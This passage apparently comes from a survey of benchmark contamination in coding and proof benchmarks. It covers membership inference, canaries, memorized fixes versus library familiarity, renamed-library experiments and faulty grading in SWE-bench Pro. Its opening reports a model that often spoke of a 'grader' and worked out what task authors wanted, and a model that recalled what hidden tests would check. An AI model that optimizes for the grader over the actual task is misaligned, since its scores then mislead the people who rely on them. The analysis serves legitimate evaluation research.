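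K3.1 Pro may also have been guessing what the tests would require, and a good guess can look like a memory. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the older K3 often referred to a "grader" in biology tasks, even when there was none, and spent a lot of effort working out what the task's author wanted. A model that was only guessing should drop its guess when the instructions contradict it, so Schaeffer and Räuker's edited tasks are better evidence of memorization than the counts.

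The rules probably entered K3.1 Pro's training after pretraining. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the model as a further trained version of K3, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) adds that it received much more reinforcement learning. This kind of training could teach a model a hidden rule even if the text of the tests never appeared in its data. If Moonshot had rewarded answers that passed the tests on these tasks, or on close copies, the model would have received more reward for staying within the required vocal ranges, and searching the pretraining corpus wouldn't reveal that.

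### Membership inference and its critics

Many of these tests are forms of membership inference, which means trying to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognize how a model's predictions on its training data differ from its predictions on other data. They tested it on commercial machine learning services, with data that included hospital discharge records. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines the task as a game in which the tester gets an item and has to say whether it came from the training set.

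Researchers who know a model's training set can check how often a membership inference method correctly guesses whether a text was in it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that outsiders can't do this for a real model. To prove that a model trained on a text, outsiders would have to show that the method rarely gives a positive result for models that didn't. But they don't know what the model trained on, and they can't afford to train another large model without the text.

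The share of flagged tasks that actually leaked depends heavily on the test's false positive rate. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks leaked and a test flags half of those. If it also flags 1% of the tasks that didn't leak, 85% of the flagged tasks leaked. If it flags 10% of the tasks that didn't leak, only 36% did.

A common workaround is to estimate the false positive rate from texts published after the model's training data ended. Those texts can't have leaked, but they differ from older texts in other ways. For example, PyTorch code from 2026 is more likely than code from early 2019 to call `torch.linalg.lstsq` instead of `torch.gels`. The newer code may be harder for the model to predict just because the training data contained fewer examples of the new function. The test would then separate old code from new, which could be mistaken for evidence of memorization. One way to check is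 to classify the texts as old or new by their vocabulary alone, without using the model. If that works as well as the membership test, the test may only be detecting when the texts were written.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these attacks also often flag texts that merely resemble something in the training set. They imagine an auditor who accuses a company in court of using sensitive data, and a company that discredits the auditor by showing how often the method fails on similar examples. For benchmarks, this objection is weaker if the similar text is a reworded copy of the task, but it still matters if the text is ordinary code, such as another function that adds up a list.

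One response is to find better comparison texts. *How Much Is Left Matters* cites a proposal to match each suspected text with similar ones that the model hasn't trained on, and to set the threshold to control the rate of false positives. For HumanEval, someone could write new tasks in the same style and keep them private. This is harder for SWE-bench because its projects are developed in public, so there are no unpublished Django fixes from 2019 to compare with the published ones.

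Another response is to test the whole benchmark at once. If leakage shifts the average result by only 0.2 standard deviations, the shift is almost impossible to detect from a single task, but across HumanEval's 164 tasks it is about 2.6 standard errors. CoDeC also combines results over a whole dataset. But if the comparison tasks are slightly harder for some other reason, combining results makes that difference easier to detect too.

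Other tests use the order of the benchmark's tasks. If that order is arbitrary, a model that hasn't trained on the benchmark file should be no more likely to favor the published order than a shuffled one. The chance that such a model assigns the published order a higher probability than all of 99 random orders is 1 in 100. The test doesn't work for a file sorted by project or date, because sorted lists are easier to predict even for a model that has never seen the file.

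Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof: canaries, watermarks and extraction of the training data. A canary is a random string that the makers of a benchmark put in its files. They can draw 1,000 strings at random, publish one and keep the others secret. Because all the strings came from the same random process, a model that was not trained on the published one has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it a higher probability than all the others. Watermarks similarly add random variations to the text itself. Qin and colleagues' continuation test is a form of extraction. If a model reproduces a long passage, including a typo, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

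OpenAI recommends that developers use canaries to filter benchmarks out of their training data. But a developer who does this can still train on copies that lack the canary, such as those made before it was added.

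## When the library being tested is in the training data

If a model fixes 80% of the Django bugs in a benchmark, it may have recalled the fixes, known Django well, or been good at fixing bugs in any code. The score alone can't separate these. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share *r* of the tasks and always passes those. On the rest, it would solve a share *g* in a library it had never seen, and knowing this particular library adds *f*. If the recalled tasks are otherwise typical, its score is

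$$S=r+(1-r)(g+f)$$

One model could score 80% through general skill alone, with *g* = 0.8. Another could reach the same score with *g* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.4. A third could recall half the tasks and solve 60% of the rest, with *g* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1. All three would have the same leaderboard score, but on equally hard bugs in a company's private code, they would solve 80%, 40% and 50%, respectively.

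### Whether familiarity should count

One view is that users want a model to be familiar with the library. Experienced developers have the same advantage, and few people would call it cheating. Benchmarks also tend to use popular libraries, so knowing them is useful in a lot of real work.

Others argue that familiarity with a library makes a model's score a poor guide to how it handles code it hasn't seen. *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that companies often build libraries for internal use only, so no public corpus contains them. Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified as mostly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known repositories and questions whether the results carry over to closed-source code.

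As with other kinds of prior exposure, the answer depends on what the score is supposed to show:

| Claim | What should count | What inflates the score |
|---|---|---|
| The model can maintain Django | General skill and knowledge of Django | Recalled fixes |
| The model can build a website with Django | General skill and knowledge of how to use Django | Recalled fixes and knowledge of Django's internals |
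| The model can repair a private library | General skill | Recalled fixes and knowledge of Django |

Fixes recalled from training data don't support any of these claims, because users bring new bugs. Differences in training data can also skew comparisons between models. If one developer trained on more Django code than another, its model may do better on Django bugs and still be the worse choice for private code.

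### Benchmark projects in The Stack

Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, used BigCode's "Am I in The Stack" tool to look up the projects behind five benchmarks of real bugs. SWE-bench Lite is a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and Defects4J is a widely used set of Java bugs. These are the shares of each benchmark's repositories that the tool found in three releases:

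| Benchmark | v1.0 | v2.0 | v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 83.3% | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| Defects4J | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| BugsInPy (Python) | 94.1% | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| BugsC++ | 60.9% | 60.9% | 65.2% |
| GitBug-Java | 61.1% | 42.6% | 38.9% |

That is 10, then 11, then 10 of SWE-bench Lite's 12 projects. The figures are less exact than they look. According to Ramos and colleagues, version 2.1 differs from 2.0 only in leaving out the code of people who opted out, yet the share for BugsC++ goes up from 2.0 to 2.1. The tool looks up repositories by name, so a renamed project could easily appear in one release and not in another.

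A later count, by Wu, He and colleagues (2026) in *BenchChecker*, is higher. They inspected The Stack v2 by hand and report that it includes all the repositories behind SWE-bench Verified, BugsInPy and Defects4J. SWE-bench Verified uses the same 12 projects as SWE-bench Lite. The counts may differ because the two teams treated forks and other copies differently, but by either count most of these projects are in the dataset.

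Finding a project in the corpus doesn't show that a model trained on a particular fix. As Ramos and colleagues note, the maintainers may have merged the fix after the snapshot. A filter may have removed the file. Even if the fix was in the corpus, it was one example among billions, so the model may not have memorized it.

### How well models predict the fixed files

Ramos and colleagues also measured how well nine open models predict the files that the benchmarks' fixes changed, in their state after the fix. For comparison, they sampled 250 Java and 250 Python files from popular 2024 repositories, after filtering out code that overlapped with older projects. Their measure is the negative log-likelihood per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. A value of 0.15 corresponds to a perplexity of 1.16, and 0.85 to a perplexity of 2.34. Lower values mean better predictions:

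| Model | Defects4J | New Java code | SWE-bench Lite | New Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Multi 6B | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 1.03 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

CodeGen-Multi has almost certainly memorized much of Defects4J, and it reproduced part of one solution word for word, including the comments. Its training data ended in 2022 and SWE-bench came out in 2023, so the model can't have seen that benchmark. Its low value on SWE-bench Lite must therefore come from the projects' own code.

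StarCoder2-7B's results show how unreliable this comparison is. The model was trained on The Stack v2, which includes nearly all of SWE-bench Lite's projects, yet it predicted their files slightly worse than the new Python files. The paper says that new repositories generally had higher values than the benchmarks, but its table shows the opposite for SWE-bench Lite in five of the nine models. Files from large, mature libraries may just be harder to predict than files from a typical new project.

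The same pattern appears in another measure, the share of attempts in which a model predicts the next five tokens exactly. CodeGen-Multi scored 82% on Defects4J and 48% on new Java code, while StarCoder2-7B scored 43% on SWE-bench Lite and 47% on new Python code.

Neither measure can show whether a model has seen the fix itself, because both cover whole files and most fixes change only a few lines. Suppose a fix changes one token in a file of 2,000, and having seen it raises the model's probability for that token from 1% to 90%. The average for the file then falls by

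$$\frac{\ln(0.90/0.01)}{2000}\approx 0.002$$

That is far too small to notice next to the differences in the table. A low value therefore shows at most that the model was trained on some version of the file, possibly the one with the bug.

### How a fix becomes ordinary code

Like Django's username fix, any merged fix stays in later snapshots until someone rewrites that code. Wu and colleagues give an example from Astropy, in which a function filled part of a matrix with ones when it should have copied in values it had already computed:

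```python
# Before the fix
cright[-right.shape[0]:, -right.shape[1]:] = 1

# After the fix
cright[-right.shape[0]:, -right.shape[1]:] = right
```

The corrected line was still in Astropy in September 2023, so The Stack v2 can contain it as current code, with nothing to mark it as a bug fix. A model that has learned this function may write `right` when someone asks it to repair the old version, even if it has never seen the bug report.

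Wu and colleagues report that The Stack v2 contains 78.9% of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified. *LessLeak-Bench* found only 10.6% of the tasks in the first StarCoder's training data, probably because it looked for close copies of whole benchmark items and not for a few corrected lines inside a large file. It is debatable whether the higher figure should count as leakage, because the fixes appear without the problem descriptions, and Yang, Lin and colleagues found that code in the training data helped large models only when it appeared with its description.

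Wu and colleagues built a two-step contamination detector. It first checks whether a model can complete rare, repeated snippets from a project. It then checks, without querying the model, whether the fix for a benchmark task was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. Every closed model they tested passed the first step for every project in SWE-bench Verified, so in practice "contaminated" meant, for those models, that the fix was still in the code at the cutoff.

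They validated the detector on three models that they say were trained on The Stack v2. Two of these, StarCoder and CodeGen2, came out in May 2023, before that dataset's snapshot, so neither can have been trained on it. The mistake may not matter much for old fixes, which earlier snapshots also contained, but it makes the reported accuracy less certain for those two models.

Removing the contaminated tasks lowered most scores. The top submission on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the agent TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed, solved 78.8% of all 500 tasks and 74.7% of the 174 that the detector classified as clean. But the clean tasks are harder on average. They include 60% of the tasks that would take a developer one to four hours, and only 29% of those that would take under 15 minutes. If we weight the clean results to match the difficulty of the full benchmark, the agent's score becomes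 77.6%, which is 1.2 points below the original.

Older models lost more. The score of GPT-4's best submission fell from 22.4% to 12.9%. With the same weighting, it still fell to 15.0%, so difficulty explains little of the drop.

Wu and colleagues emphasize that the scores of all ten top submissions fell by more than a fifth on the one-to-four-hour tasks. But there are only 42 of these tasks, and TRAE solved 10 of the 17 contaminated ones and 9 of the 25 clean ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The other nine submissions don't add much evidence, since they attempted the same tasks and most used closely related Claude models.

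Tasks with the same time estimate may also differ in difficulty. The detector usually flags a fix only if every part of it has a close match in the later code, so a long fix is more likely to count as clean than a one-line fix. Long fixes are also usually harder.

### Knowing a later version of the library

Knowledge of a library can help a model pass even when the task is to add something new. In one Django task, users wanted a way to stop people from adding new records through a model formset, a group of forms for editing database records. The hidden tests require the option to be named `edit_only`, so a working solution that called it `allow_new` would fail.

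OpenAI found this case while investigating 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved even though they seemed almost impossible. In its reasoning, the model recalled an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It noted that the code provided was a development version of 4.1, so the option might not exist yet, and that hidden tests would check for the new behavior. OpenAI says the model correctly identified version 4.1, but this overstates the model's certainty, since its reasoning included "maybe" and also named 4.2.

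The model could have learned this from Django's release notes, its documentation or any later copy of its source, without seeing the benchmark task. It might also have guessed the name, since the request describes an "edit only" view. But given the reference to version numbers, it more likely knew the name from later Django versions.

This knowledge is useful to someone who uses Django today, because a model should use an option's existing name rather than invent one. But the developer who wrote the original fix couldn't look up the name in a later release, and neither can anyone adding a feature to private software. So this pass is very weak evidence that a model can design a feature from a description.

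### Finding the right file from a bug report

Another way to study familiarity is to ask a model which file needs to change to fix a bug, without showing it the code or a list of files. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models only the project's name and the bug report. A model succeeded if it named one of the files that the original fix changed.

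The team used SWE-bench Verified, a sample from the rest of SWE-bench, 217 newer issues from the same 12 projects, and 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. The averages below come from the scores in its charts. The last column leaves out reports that contain a file path or an import statement:

| Source of the bug reports | All reports | No path or import in the report |
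|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Other popular projects | 50.4% | 37.4% |

(The paper's text gives a range of 50–68% for the newer issues, but its chart shows 43–59%.)

Liang and colleagues see two kinds of memorization, one of particular tasks and one of SWE-bench's projects in general. Their results support the first better than the second. The models scored higher on issues that are in SWE-bench, but on newer issues they did no better with SWE-bench's projects than with the others, so they don't seem to know Django's layout much better than PyTorch's.

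Recall of the tasks would explain that, but so would older bugs being easier to locate. Some files may also have moved since the models' training data ended, which would make newer issues harder. The other projects may have more files, but the paper doesn't report how many. The small gap between SWE-bench Verified and the rest of SWE-bench is even easier to explain, because the developers who screened the Verified tasks threw out tasks with vague descriptions.

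Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on two Claude models, with and without a list of the project's files. They compared SWE-bench Verified with two other sources of issues. One was BeetleBox, from which they took issues in five projects such as Ansible and LangChain. The other was SWE-rebench, which regularly adds new issues. These are the results for Claude 3.5:

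| Source of the issues | Report only: at least one file | Report only: every file | With file list: at least one file | With file list: every file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 65.0% | 83.6% | 76.0% |
| BeetleBox | 43.0% | 12.2% | 68.6% | 21.0% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 34.9% | 17.4% | 87.2% | 43.1% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34.0% | 12.0% | 74.0% | 28.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues stress that, outside SWE-bench Verified, the models rarely found every file a fix changed. But they didn't control for how many files each fix changed. When a fix changes only one file, a model that finds any of the changed files has found all of them. Given only the bug report, when Claude found at least one changed file, it found all of them 89% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 28% of the time on BeetleBox. This is probably just because BeetleBox fixes change more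 files.

The figures for at least one file are a fairer comparison. With only the report, Claude was about twice as successful on SWE-bench Verified as on the January 2025 issues. With the list of files, it did slightly better on the January issues. If its advantage on SWE-bench Verified had come from remembering which file each fix changed, it should have kept some of it with the list. It seems to have done better mainly because it knew what files the projects contain, which is library exposure. That explanation fits less well with BeetleBox and the September issues, where a gap of 10 to 15 points remained.

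A file's path can sometimes be guessed from a report alone, so Prathifkumar and colleagues go too far in arguing that the task should be logically impossible without the code. Anyone who has worked on Django's login code could guess that a report about Django's username validator concerns `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. A Python import such as `from sklearn.linear_model import Ridge` also gives away most of a path, which is why Liang and colleagues reported results that excluded reports containing such imports.

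### The same problem in a renamed library

Researchers can also keep the problem the same and make the library unfamiliar. In 2022, Zan and colleagues took 101 short pandas problems and renamed everything related to the library. The library became `monkey`, a dataframe became a knowledgeframe, and the function `isin` became `iscontain`. Codex's pass@1 fell from 18.88% to 1.47%.

The drop is large, but it is weak evidence about skill, because the model received no documentation and had to guess the new names. *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) lists many of them. `tail` became `last_tail`, `value_counts` became `counts_value_num`, and NumPy's `flatten` became `convert_into_one_dim` in a similar set of problems. Even an expert pandas programmer wouldn't guess `counts_value_num`. The experiment shows that hardly any score is left without the formula's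 *f*, but the same would be true for a programmer of any ability.

A fairer test provides the documentation. Zan and colleagues gave smaller models the name, arguments and a one-sentence description of each function that the reference solution uses. They also wrote 50 problems for TorchData, a library that came out after the training data of one of these models, CodeGen 350M, had ended. These are CodeGen's pass@1 scores:

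| Library | No documentation | Needed functions described |
|---|---|---|
| TorchData (new) | 6.72% | 9.84% |
| Renamed pandas | 0.95% | 2.14% |
| Renamed NumPy | 5.15% | 9.47% |

The model solved few problems even when it was given the right functions, but it was a very small model from 2022. Jain and colleagues got a much larger gain from StarCoder2-3B when they put the needed cloud function in the prompt, and most of their tasks only required completing a call. Documentation can make up for much of a model's unfamiliarity with a library when the rest of the problem is easy.

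The table also shows that renamed libraries differ from new ones. CodeGen did better on TorchData without documentation than on renamed pandas with it. The problems differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but TorchData's functions have ordinary names such as `cycle` and `concat`. Designers of real libraries, public or private, usually try to pick names programmers can guess.

### Renaming a whole project

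Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, applied the idea to SWE-bench Verified with newer models. Their system shows the model new names for the project's files, classes and functions, then converts the model's commands back to the real names before running them. For example, Django's `QuerySet` can become `LedgerSuite`. The system doesn't change Python's own names or those of outside libraries.

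The team also tried rewording the bug report, reordering the definitions in a file, and rewriting the code near the bug so that it behaves the same but looks different. These are the pass@1 scores, with Gemini tested only on 300 tasks that had shown the strongest signs of leakage:

| Model | Original | New names only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
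| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

New names accounted for most of the drop in scores. Rewording the bug report did not change the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points. Rewriting the code near the bug lowered scores by 1 to 3 points. If the models had mostly been reproducing memorized fixes, changing the code that the fix applies to should have lowered their scores more.

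The models also needed more actions. DeepSeek's average rose from 46 actions per task to 100, and over 80% of the additional actions were spent exploring the project. In one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but produced the same patch both times. So familiarity sometimes saves time without changing the result, and a pass rate doesn't measure that saving.

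Renaming removes two advantages, because a model that doesn't recognize Django can neither use what it knows about Django nor easily recall the fix. It may also make the task harder for everyone. Even a programmer who had never heard of Django could guess that `QuerySet` has something to do with database queries, and would probably be slower if the class were called `LedgerSuite`.

To check for this, Chen, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench issues from after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the original names and the same number with all four changes, and they conclude that the changes don't make the tasks harder. But on SWE-bench Verified, the same model lost about a quarter of its passes. A similar loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

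The control also changes two things at once, since the issues are new and most come from different projects. A better control would use new issues from Django. The model couldn't have memorized those fixes, so if renaming still lowered its score, the drop would have to come from its knowledge of Django or from the worse names. Renaming a project released after the training data ended would show how much the worse names matter on their own.

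### Proof libraries

The same problem comes up with proof languages such as Lean. The library is even harder to separate from the benchmark there, because a proof library consists of statements followed by their proofs. If a benchmark takes a theorem from Lean's library mathlib, a corpus with mathlib's source contains the task and its reference solution next to each other, whereas Django's source contains only the corrected code.

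A library's license partly determines whether a corpus includes it. Mathlib has a permissive license and is on GitHub, so The Stack v2 should include it. Coq's standard library has a weak copyleft license, so releases of The Stack after the first should contain little of it, though they should contain many proofs that use it.

A theorem that isn't in the library may still be easy for a model that knows the library well. For example, this Lean theorem states that 2 divides *n*(*n* + 1) for every natural number *n*:

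```lean
theorem two_dvd_mul_succ (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) :=
  (Nat.even_mul_succ_self n).two_dvd
```

The proof takes one line because mathlib has a lemma, `Nat.even_mul_succ_self`, that *n*(*n* + 1) is even. Without this lemma, a model has to prove that fact itself, for example by treating even and odd *n* separately. A model that writes the one-line proof may have trained on this exact theorem, memorized the lemma, or worked out what kind of lemma it needed and guessed the name from mathlib's naming rules. All three produce the same proof, which Lean accepts.

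Mathematicians who use Lean constantly reuse lemmas, so anyone who wants to add to mathlib needs to know what it contains. Recalling a complete proof from the library is less useful, because a user who needs a theorem that is already in mathlib can cite it. A test on mathlib's own theorems is therefore mainly useful for predicting how a model will do on new ones, and recall makes that prediction too optimistic.

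Deleting the tested theorems from the training data would only partly solve this, because Mathlib often proves closely related versions of the same fact. For instance, it has a separate lemma that *n*(*n* + 1) is even for integers, and a model trained on that lemma would have little trouble proving the version for natural numbers.

Proofs also depend on exact names. When the community moved mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4, `nat.even_mul_succ_self` became `Nat.even_mul_succ_self`, and many other names and much of the syntax changed. A corpus from 2023 can contain both versions. Lean 4 rejects the old name, so a model can fail by giving the old name of a lemma it could otherwise use correctly.

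The equivalent of private code is a project with its own definitions. A company that wants to prove its payment software correct will define its own accounts and transactions, and mathlib has no lemmas about them. Facts about whole numbers or lists will still be useful, but the model has to find or prove the lemmas about accounts within the project. A high score on theorems about numbers doesn't show that it can do that.

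## Benchmarks designed to limit prior exposure

Since outsiders can't prove that a closed model never trained on an existing benchmark, some benchmark makers try to prevent the exposure. Some use problems newer than the training data, some use code that model developers can't easily train on, and others alter tasks that models may have been trained on. Each method prevents only some kinds of exposure.

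### Problems dated after the training data

For *LiveCodeBench* (2024), Jain, Han and colleagues collected problems from programming contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and recorded the date of each contest. The 2024 version had 511 problems, from May 2023 to May 2024. To test a new model, an evaluator uses only problems published after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If the developer hasn't published a cutoff, the evaluator uses the model's release date.

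Testing a model only on problems published after its training cutoff excludes copies of those problems and their posted solutions, whether exact or reworded, as long as the cutoff covers every stage of training. It doesn't exclude older problems that happen to ask for the same thing. Prior exposure to libraries also remains, but it matters little for contest problems because their solutions rarely need more than the standard library.

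The dates also provide a test for leakage. If a model does much better on problems from before its training cutoff than on later ones, it may have trained on the earlier ones. Jain, Han and colleagues found that scores dropped sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023 for a DeepSeek model, after October 2023 for GPT-4o, and after January 2024 for Mistral's Codestral. If the contests had become harder at some point, all three models' scores should have dropped at the same time.

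A gap between old and new problems can also have causes other than leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known only after the models' cutoffs. No outcome could have leaked, yet four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier questions. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency, a model's legitimate advantage on subjects close to its cutoff. They prove that scores alone can't separate recency from leakage, which also means that the absence of a gap doesn't rule out leakage.

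They suggest two ways to get more information. One is to look for a sudden jump at the cutoff, because recency should fade gradually while leakage stops at once. The other is to compare the model with a control model that can't have trained on any of the problems. If *s* is the share of problems solved, *M* the tested model and *C* the control, the estimated effect of leakage is

$$(s_M^{\text{old}}-s_M^{\text{new}})-(s_C^{\text{old}}-s_C^{\text{new}})$$

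Suppose the tested model solves 60% of the old problems and 45% of the new ones, while the control solves 50% and 42%. The tested model lost 15 points and the control lost 8, so the estimated effect of leakage is 7 points. This assumes that both models would have lost the same amount without leakage. A very weak control breaks that assumption because it solves almost none of the old problems and its score can't fall much, so the method overstates the leakage.

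Tests of leading models' forecasts with these methods showed one sign of leakage at a cutoff, but no significant leakage in five models that did better on the older questions. Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis on LiveCodeBench, where some of the reported gaps could also shrink.

Some evidence suggests that memorization caused the LiveCodeBench drops. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to reword 400 of the problems so that the same solutions still worked. On the reworded problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop after their cutoffs. If the newer problems had just been harder, rewording shouldn't have removed the drop. The models had probably learned to connect the original wording with a solution. A benchmark of reworded problems can therefore show no drop at the cutoff even if a model trained on the originals.

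Problems selected by release date stay new only until models are trained on more recent data. LiveCodeBench's sixth release has 1,055 problems, the latest from April 2025. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, still used that release in September 2026. A model whose training data ends after April 2025 could have seen any of those problems during training.

### New issues in old repositories

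SWE-bench Live and SWE-rebench apply the same idea to whole projects by continually adding recent GitHub issues. A model whose training data ended before anyone had reported a Django bug can't have trained on the report or the fix. New issues therefore prevent leakage, but the model may still have trained on fifteen years of the library's code.

In a control test on 110 new SWE-rebench issues, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the projects. This didn't change GPT-5.4-mini's score, but the model needed more actions, and the increase was larger in old, widely used projects. The model had presumably been finding its way around those projects partly from memory, even though the issues were new.

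New issues can also be harder or easier than old ones. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of the SWE-rebench issues, a gap of almost 30 points. This gap can't all be attributed to leakage, because disguising the SWE-bench projects lowered the score by only 11 points. SWE-bench Verified also contains many easy tasks, including 161 that require changing only one or two lines.

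A fairer comparison would match old and new issues by project, size of the fix and time a developer would need. Small monthly batches make this difficult. With 110 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Chen, Yang and colleagues also note that refreshed benchmarks cover a limited range of issue types. Evaluators can get more issues by collecting them over a longer period, but more of those issues will then predate the newest models.

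### Copyleft and commercial code in SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, relied on restricting the code instead of using recent tasks. The team, from the data company Scale AI, made 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories and divided them into three sets:

| Set | Repositories | Tasks | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 11 with strong copyleft licenses | 731 | Tasks and results published |
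| Held-out | 12 others with strong copyleft licenses | 858 | Tasks private |
| Commercial | 18 private codebases from startups | 276 | Only results published |

The tasks are much larger than those in SWE-bench, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files. A model is less likely to reproduce a solution that long from memory.

The commercial set gives the strongest protection. Its code isn't on GitHub, so a public crawl can't include the tasks or the projects. But startups build on public libraries, which a model may still have seen in training. Testing a commercial model also means sending it the private code, which the model's developer could keep and train on.

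The held-out tasks are private, but their repositories are public, so a corpus could contain the original fixes. The public and held-out sets come from the same kind of project, so comparing scores on the two would show whether publishing the tasks has inflated scores. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* says held-out results will not appear on the public leaderboards.

The public set relies mostly on its license for protection. A company may leave code under a copyleft license such as the GPL out of its training data because it worries that the license's conditions could extend to a model trained on the code, or to code the model writes. Scale Labs calls the license a "legal deterrent". A company that considers training lawful, or doesn't check licenses, can still download the code from GitHub.

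Developers who exclude copyleft repositories can still end up with code from them. Popescu (2025), in *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code*, collected files from GitHub repositories under strong copyleft licenses and looked for identical files in six public training datasets. Of the 514 million files in those datasets, 38 million had an exact copy in a copyleft repository. The share was at least 5% in every dataset.

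This can happen when someone copies a GPL file into a project labeled with the permissive MIT license, because a filter that checks only the project's license will accept the file. Copying is very common on GitHub. Popescu cites a study of 428 million files, only 85 million of which were distinct.

But not all of the 38 million files started out as copyleft code. A GPL project may include a file that its author originally released under the MIT license, and an exact match doesn't show who copied whom. Some of the six datasets were also built without any attempt to exclude copyleft code. The search covered only identical files in a sample of repositories, though, so it missed altered copies and projects outside the sample. Popescu also extracted the opening comments of 171 million files, and 16 million of those comments referred to a copyleft license.

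The licenses may be one reason why OpenAI's February 2026 audit found fewer signs of leakage in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. Pro's longer fixes and shorter time online could also explain the difference, and the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Scores on public and commercial code

Scale tests models on both the public and the commercial set. The results for the newer two models below come from Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*, a secondhand page that credits Scale for them:

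| Model | Public set | Commercial set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% |

The lower scores on commercial code may be due to models having trained on the public projects, but Deng and colleagues' explanation, that company code is harder, is just as plausible. For Opus 4.1 and 4.6, the gap is within the margin of error. Exposure doesn't easily explain the sharp change from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, since Anthropic probably didn't stop training on public code between the two. Scale also used a different agent program for Opus 4.6 on the public set, so the scores aren't fully comparable.

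The paper's tables show an even larger gap for Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 42.7% on public code and 9.1% on commercial code. These scores probably aren't directly comparable, because public scores rose sharply when Scale reran the models (GPT-5 went from about 23% to 41.8%), and Scale doesn't seem to have done the same rerun for the commercial scores.

The best public score on Scale's leaderboard in the fall of 2026 was 61.5%, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Developers report much higher scores using their own agent programs, up to 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 according to Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* (2026). These scores aren't directly comparable with Scale's, because developers choose their own tools and limits.

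### Faulty grading in SWE-bench Pro

Limiting exposure doesn't help much if the tests misjudge answers. In May 2026, the company Datacurve audited 30 random SWE-bench Pro tasks. It ran ten agent configurations three times on each task and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. By that standard, the benchmark's tests rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the incorrect ones. One task's tests imported a function called `parseRpmQfLine`, a name that didn't appear in the task. An agent's patch failed because it implemented the same logic without a separate function.

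Datacurve has an interest in the result because it makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, which had error rates of 1.1% and 0.3% in the same audit. The judge can also be wrong, and 30 tasks are a small sample. But OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after a larger audit. Its agent-assisted review found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and its human reviewers found 249. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation to use SWE-bench Pro.

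These errors make high scores harder to interpret. If a model solves a share *p* of the tasks and Datacurve's error rates apply, its expected score is

$$0.76p+0.085(1-p)$$

A perfect model would score only 76%, yet developers report scores well above that. Newer models may be better at guessing unstated names, or the error rates may not apply to them. These models may also have seen the original projects and learned names like `parseRpmQfLine` from them.

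Faulty tests can also penalize prior exposure to a project. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The original programmer mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark copied tests that require this mistake. The project later fixed the operator, so a model that reproduces the corrected version from its training data would fail the task.

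### Private code and newly written tasks

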